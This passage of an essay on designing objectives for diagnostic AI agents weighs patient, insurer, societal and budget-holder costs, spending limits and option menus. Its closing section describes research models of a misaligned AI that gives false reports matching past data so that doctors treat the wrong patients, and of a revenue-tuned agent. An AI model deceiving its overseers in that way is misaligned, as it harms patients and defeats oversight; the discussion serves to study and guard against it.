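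So an agent should not decide on its own to order fewer tests for a poorer patient. It should recommend the same test to both women on medical grounds, tell each what she would pay, and look for a cheaper place to have it done. The poorer woman may still decline, but she will know what she is giving up. The agent needs to explain the benefit as well as the price, because patients who face higher prices often cut back on valuable care as well as care of little value.

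### Everyone's costs

The societal perspective counts every effect on every person:

objective = all health gains − all resources used

Payments disappear from this formula because one party's payment is another's income. Let the patient pay a, the insurer pay b, and the hospital spend m to perform the test:

- patient: health gain − a
- insurer: −b
- hospital: a + b − m
- total: health gain − m

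For the patient at 2%, the three amounts are $260, −$750 and $800, which add up to $310. If she were uninsured and paid $2,400, they would be −$1,990, $0 and $2,300, which also add up to $310. Under the societal perspective, the recommended test is therefore the same whatever her insurance, and a hospital can't change it by raising its price.

The standard American guidance on what to count is *Recommendations of the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine* (2016). The panel of experts in economic evaluation recommends that every study report two analyses. One uses the perspective of the health care sector, which includes medical costs whether an insurer or the patient pays them. The other uses the societal perspective. The panel also recommends an "impact inventory", a table that lists the consequences inside and outside health care so that readers can see what a study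 has left out.

The inventory covers effects on the length and quality of life, current and future medical costs, the patient's time, unpaid care by relatives, and transportation. Outside health care, it includes lost work, household production, and effects on social services, the courts, education, housing and the environment. Most of these won't matter for a single scan, but several can change the answer. The table below adds some of them for the patient at 2%, using invented amounts.

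| Consequence | Average amount per patient |
|---|---|
| Health gain from the test | $410 |
| Resources the hospital uses for the test | −$100 |
| The patient's time and travel | −$120 |
| Treatment for the 11.6% who test positive, at $2,000 each | −$232 |
| Later care avoided for the 1.8% who are sick and get treated, at $20,000 each | $360 |
| Total | $318 |

Without the last row, the total would be −$42 and the agent should not order the test. None of the research agents described earlier counts treatment or later care, which are the two largest costs in this table.

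The resource cost is also easy to get wrong. An analyst who used the $900 price instead of the $100 resource cost would get a net benefit of −$482. If the scanner is fully booked and the patient's test delays someone else's, causing that person $500 of harm, the real cost of the patient's test is $600 and it should wait.

One objection to the societal perspective is that it treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The payments cancel only if that is true. If a dollar matters three times as much to the patient because she is poor, her $150 counts as $450 and the simple total falls from $310 to $10. Counting lost wages would also lead the agent to test better-paid patients more readily. If early treatment saves a sick patient three months of work, the test is worth an extra $270 on average for someone who earns $60,000 a year and twice that for someone who earns $120,000. A designer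 can avoid this by using the average wage for everyone or leaving wages out, though either choice is itself a judgment about fairness.

Another objection is that the Second Panel wrote for studies that inform policy, and a doctor treating one patient isn't making policy. Tilburt and Sulmasy's *Context and scale* (2017) helps answer this by distinguishing "micro" decisions, which one person makes about another, from "macro" decisions, which a government or organization makes for a large group. Ordering a CT scan for one patient's headache is a micro decision. Setting λ in an agent that thousands of doctors use is a macro decision, even though it takes effect one patient at a time. Many opponents of bedside rationing accept that somebody has to set limits and object only to doctors doing so for their own patients. They could consistently accept a λ that a legitimate public body set but reject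 one that a doctor or hospital adjusted privately.

### The budget-holder's costs

A public system with a fixed budget usually has a narrower aim, which is to get as much health as possible for the money it has. England's NHS largely works this way. The objective is

health gains − λ × spending from the budget

where λ reflects the health that the same money would produce elsewhere in the system.

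This perspective is the easiest to defend against the complaint that savings from rationing go to an insurance company. If the budget is fixed and pays only for care, the money not spent on one patient's scan can pay for another patient's treatment. An American insurer could keep the savings as profit, which makes refusing the same scan harder to justify.

Its weakness is that costs outside the budget don't count. An agent could save the system $50 by sending a patient to a hospital two hours away, which would cost her a day's wages. What the system pays can also differ from the resources a test uses. If the system owns the scanner and has free time on it, the test for the patient at 2% costs it $100 and is worth ordering. If it buys the same scan from a private hospital for $900, the test isn't worth ordering, even though it uses the same resources and her risk is the same.

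A manager can defend the refusal by pointing out that the other $800 has left the budget and won't pay for anyone's care. This is a good argument for a manager with no power over prices, but the government can negotiate prices or buy scanners, and the agent's refusals at $900 would be a reason to do so.

### Clinical value first, then a spending limit

Both the societal and the budget-holder's objectives combine health and money in a single score. A two-step design would keep health and money separate. In the first step, the agent ignores money and estimates each test's expected health gain minus its harms to the patient. In the second step, it applies a spending limit that an accountable body has set and published.

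For the patient at 2%, the first step adds 0.0041 QALYs. At a cost of $900, that is about $220,000 per QALY, so a limit of $100,000 per QALY would rule the test out. At a cost of $100, it is about $24,000 per QALY, and the agent would order the test.

A weighted sum with λ set at 0.00001 QALYs per dollar would give the same two answers. The two designs are mathematically equivalent when the limit is a price per QALY, so the two-step design doesn't save more money or more lives. Its advantage is that the record would show that the test would have helped the patient but the limit ruled it out. With a weighted sum, the doctor might see only that the test ranked fourth, and couldn't tell whether the reason was medical or financial.

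The American Medical Association expects doctors to disclose when resource constraints play a role in a decision, which they can't do unless they know about those constraints. Even human doctors often don't disclose this. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of physicians in internal medicine, found that hidden rationing occurs and that salaried physicians were less likely than those in private practice to tell patients about it. It concludes that higher-level policies, informed by public and expert opinion, can reduce the need for bedside rationing.

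Separate steps also make errors easier to find. If the agent underestimates the risk for recently discharged patients, as doctors did with lung clots, an auditor can find the error by comparing its estimates with the patients' outcomes. With a single score, the auditor couldn't tell an underestimated risk from a strict λ.

The second step, though, has to compare each test's gain with its cost, rather than work down the clinical ranking until the money runs out. Suppose a clinic has $900 left. One patient could have a $900 test worth $1,775 in health, and three others could each have a $300 test worth $1,000. A clinic that followed the clinical ranking would order the $900 test, but the three cheaper tests would produce $3,000 of health for the same money.

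Ubel gives a good reason to doubt that any such limit would hold. In the 1990s Oregon listed which services its Medicaid program would and would not pay for, and planned to use the savings to cover more people. According to Ubel, the plan "has not saved a dime", because doctors found additional diagnoses that got their patients' treatment paid for. Doctors could get around an agent's limit in a similar way. If the test costs $900, it becomes worth ordering at a risk of 3.1%, so a doctor would only need to exaggerate the patient's symptoms slightly to get it ordered.

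Auditors could catch some of this gaming by checking whether a doctor's patients turn out to be as sick as described. A sensible limit would also help, since doctors have more reason to get around a rule they think hurts their patients. But no published trial has tested a two-step diagnostic agent, so how much gaming would occur is unknown.

It is also unclear which body would be accountable. In England, NICE is an obvious candidate. In the United States, federal law bars Medicare from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold, and each private insurer would set its own limit. According to *Doctors as Resource Stewards*, supporters of leaving decisions to doctors also argue that doctors understand the consequences of medical choices better than managers do. The two-step design partly answers this objection by basing the medical estimate on clinical evidence. If insurers published their limits, patients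 could at least compare them, which they can't do now.

### Letting the patient's values change the ranking

The proposals so far all fix one set of values for everyone. In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that designers should instead make medical AI "value-flexible", so that each patient's own values shape how it ranks treatments. She was writing about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments for individual patients. A ranking needs a goal, such as the longest survival, but a patient may care more about avoiding pain or staying at home. McDougall worried that such programs would bring back paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor.

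A value-flexible diagnostic agent would ask the patient about her priorities before choosing tests:

objective = the health gain, as the patient herself values it − the burdens, as she values them

This can change the answer for the patient with a 2% risk, since the test is worth nothing to her if she minds needless treatment twice as much as the standard figures assume. Another patient with the same risk might consider a missed disease far worse, which would make the test worth more than $410 to her, so a single ranking would be wrong for at least one of them.

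However, the patient can say only how much she minds a needle, a delay or paying her $150. If the agent asks whether the test is also worth her insurer's $750, she has little reason to say no, since she won't pay it. Value-flexibility therefore improves the benefit term of the formula but doesn't determine whose costs to count. It could be combined with a public limit on shared costs, with her values determining the choices within that limit.

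Asking patients also raises practical problems. Their answers can change with the wording of the questions, and a patient in pain may not have a settled view on false alarms. The language models that researchers tested mostly failed to follow a trade-off stated in a prompt, so a designer would do better to put the patient's answers into an explicit calculation.

An agent can reduce the burden on patients by asking about their values only when the answers could change whether it orders a test. If a patient would want the test under any reasonable set of values, the agent does not need to ask.

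### Showing several options

Wachter's remedy, as Owens and Bettelheim report it, is to show clinicians several options with their trade-offs, which leaves the choice to them. For the patient at 2%, the screen might look like this:

| | Test now | Don't test |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people treated, of 20 in every 1,000 such patients | 18 | 0 |
| Healthy people treated needlessly, of 980 | 98 | 0 |
| Cost to the patient | $150 | $0 |
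| Cost to her insurer | $750 | $0 |
| Hospital's profit | $800 | $0 |

The best argument for this proposal is that when several options are defensible, the doctor and patient should know how they differ. A table like this would also show a conflict of interest that an ordinary recommendation would not, if the hospital were willing to include the last row.

But a busy doctor can't study a table for each of the dozen tests that an agent might suggest, and will often take whichever option comes first. De Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, argues that an AI recommendation changes the position of a doctor who is kept "in the loop". The recommendation frames the case, and a doctor who departs from it may have to justify doing so. If the outcome is bad, a doctor who followed the AI shares the responsibility with the hospital and the vendor, while one who rejected its advice may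 look reckless.

Showing doctors several options would ease that pressure, because no single one is "the" recommendation. It could also add to the pressure, because a doctor who chooses "don't test" leaves a record of having seen the other option, which a lawyer could use if the patient turns out to be sick. De Melo-Martín describes how an AI's output can turn a suggestion into "how could you ignore this?" A menu might therefore increase testing, even if its designers meant it to be neutral. A trial could check this by giving some doctors a menu and others a single recommendation, and by varying which option comes first.

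Someone also has to decide which options appear on the screen. A hospital could list an MRI and a CT scan but leave out waiting six weeks. Ubel observes that doctors often make trade-offs between cost and quality without recognizing them. Showing the trade-offs would help doctors recognize them, as long as the screen includes the cheap options.

When an agent places orders itself, no doctor chooses from the menu. The agent could ask the patient to choose, but a patient who is unconscious or confused can't. It then needs a default, which contains an exchange rate and a perspective like any other objective. Wachter's proposal can therefore reduce how many decisions depend on a built-in objective, but some decisions will still depend on one.

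One way to make the menu practical is to show it to the doctor only when the choice of perspective changes the answer. At a 5% risk, the insured patient, her insurer and society would all gain from the test, so the agent can recommend it without a menu. At 1%, none of them would gain, so the agent can advise against the test. At 2%, the patient and society would gain but the insurer would lose, so the agent should show who gains and who pays.

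### Which disagreements are about facts

Evidence could settle some of the disputes between these proposals, but others would remain even if everyone agreed on every number.

| Proposal | Would the insured patient at 2% get the test? | Main dispute about facts | Main dispute about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to her health | Yes | How much money would avoiding useless tests save? | May a small benefit to her outweigh any cost to others? |
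| Her health and her money | Yes, but not if she were uninsured | How would the bill affect her life? | Should ability to pay affect her care? |
| Everyone's costs | Yes, if the scanner has free time | What does one more test use up? | Is a dollar worth the same to everyone? |
| The budget-holder's costs | Yes at $100, no at $900 | What else would the money buy? | May a public system ignore costs outside its budget? |
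| Two steps | It depends on the limit | Would doctors get around the limit? | Who may set the limit, and how high? |
| Her own values | It depends on her answers | Are her answers stable? | How far should her wishes decide how to spend others' money? |
| Several options | It depends on who chooses | Do doctors choose, or take the first option? | Should the doctor or the patient decide? |

People sometimes mistake factual disputes for disputes about values, and vice versa. Opponents of bedside rationing predict that patients will lose trust in their doctors, which sounds like a moral objection but is partly empirical. Researchers could tell some patients about a spending limit and not others, then measure how openly both groups talk about their symptoms. "This test is unnecessary" sounds like a medical fact, and at 1% it is one, because no result would change the treatment. But at 2% it means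 that a benefit worth $410 is too small to pay for, which is a value judgment.

### When nobody knows whose side the agent is on

All these proposals assume that the agent will pursue the objective its owner chooses, but a hospital that buys an agent may not know what objective it learned in training. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model this problem for a treatment decision and ask how much information to give an AI that may be working against the person who relies on it.

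In their model, a designer knows from past data what share of a group needs treatment. The designer chooses which facts about the patients the AI may use, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats everyone whose reported chance of needing treatment is at least 50%. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI gives the report that leads to the lowest score while still matching the past data, since the designer would detect a mismatch.

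Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and a trait such as a pattern in their heartbeat marks exactly those patients. An aligned AI reports this, the designer treats those patients, and the average score is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that none of the patients with the trait need treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the past data. The designer then treats the 60% who don't need it, and the average score is −0.6. A hospital that checked only the agent's overall averages would miss the false report.

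The designer can protect against needless treatment by limiting how many patients the AI can influence. If 25% of a group needs treatment and the AI sees only a trait that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause needless treatment in at most that 1%. It can't get the other 99% treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the data.

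How much information the designer should share with the AI depends on how likely the AI is to be misaligned and how common the need for treatment is. When less than a third of a group needs treatment, the designer should share all of it if the AI is more likely aligned than not, and none otherwise. When the proportion is closer to half, sharing only part of the information can be best. If 40% need treatment, for example, the designer should share everything when the chance of misalignment is below one in three and nothing when it is above one in two. Between those thresholds, the designer should give the AI a trait that singles out only about 20% of the patients.

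Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose how strong the evidence may be. When no more than a third of patients need treatment and the designer is moderately worried, the best information to share can identify some patients who definitely need treatment but leaves the rest grouped together. The AI can then argue decisively for treating a patient but never against it.

These results assume that a needless treatment does as much harm as a correct one does good. In the worked example, treating a sick person does ten times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, which favors sharing. Suppose the hospital shares with an AI a trait found in 2% of the patients whose risk is 2%. At best, all the sick patients have the trait, and the gain averages $1,000 per patient. At worst, only healthy patients have it, and the loss averages $100 per patient. Sharing the trait is worthwhile unless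 the AI is more than about 91% likely to be misaligned, though few real traits could be so informative.

The model is about medical facts, but the same reasoning suggests a precaution for the two-step design. The part of the agent that estimates clinical value doesn't need data on the patient's insurance, her income or the hospital's profit on each test. Withholding them makes the estimates less likely to favor profitable patients. The second step needs the prices, but it is simple enough to inspect. Some bias could remain, because an address or a job title can indicate income.

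In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either fully aligned or fully adversarial, and they leave partial alignment for future work. Most misaligned diagnostic agents would probably be partly aligned. An agent tuned to a fee-for-service hospital's revenue orders the test for the patient at 2% because the hospital gets $800, not to harm her, and she also gains $260.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) deals with such intermediate cases. It shows that handing every kind of decision to an AI requires its values to match one's own almost perfectly, but handing over particular kinds can be rational even with moderate misalignment if the AI is sufficiently more accurate or can do more than the person could. For an insured patient, the revenue-tuned agent makes the right choice whenever her risk is between 1.4% and 46%, because the test is worth more to her than its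 $150 cost in that range. A hospital could use a separate program to estimate each patient's risk, let the agent order the test for insured patients in that range, and require a doctor's decision for everyone else.
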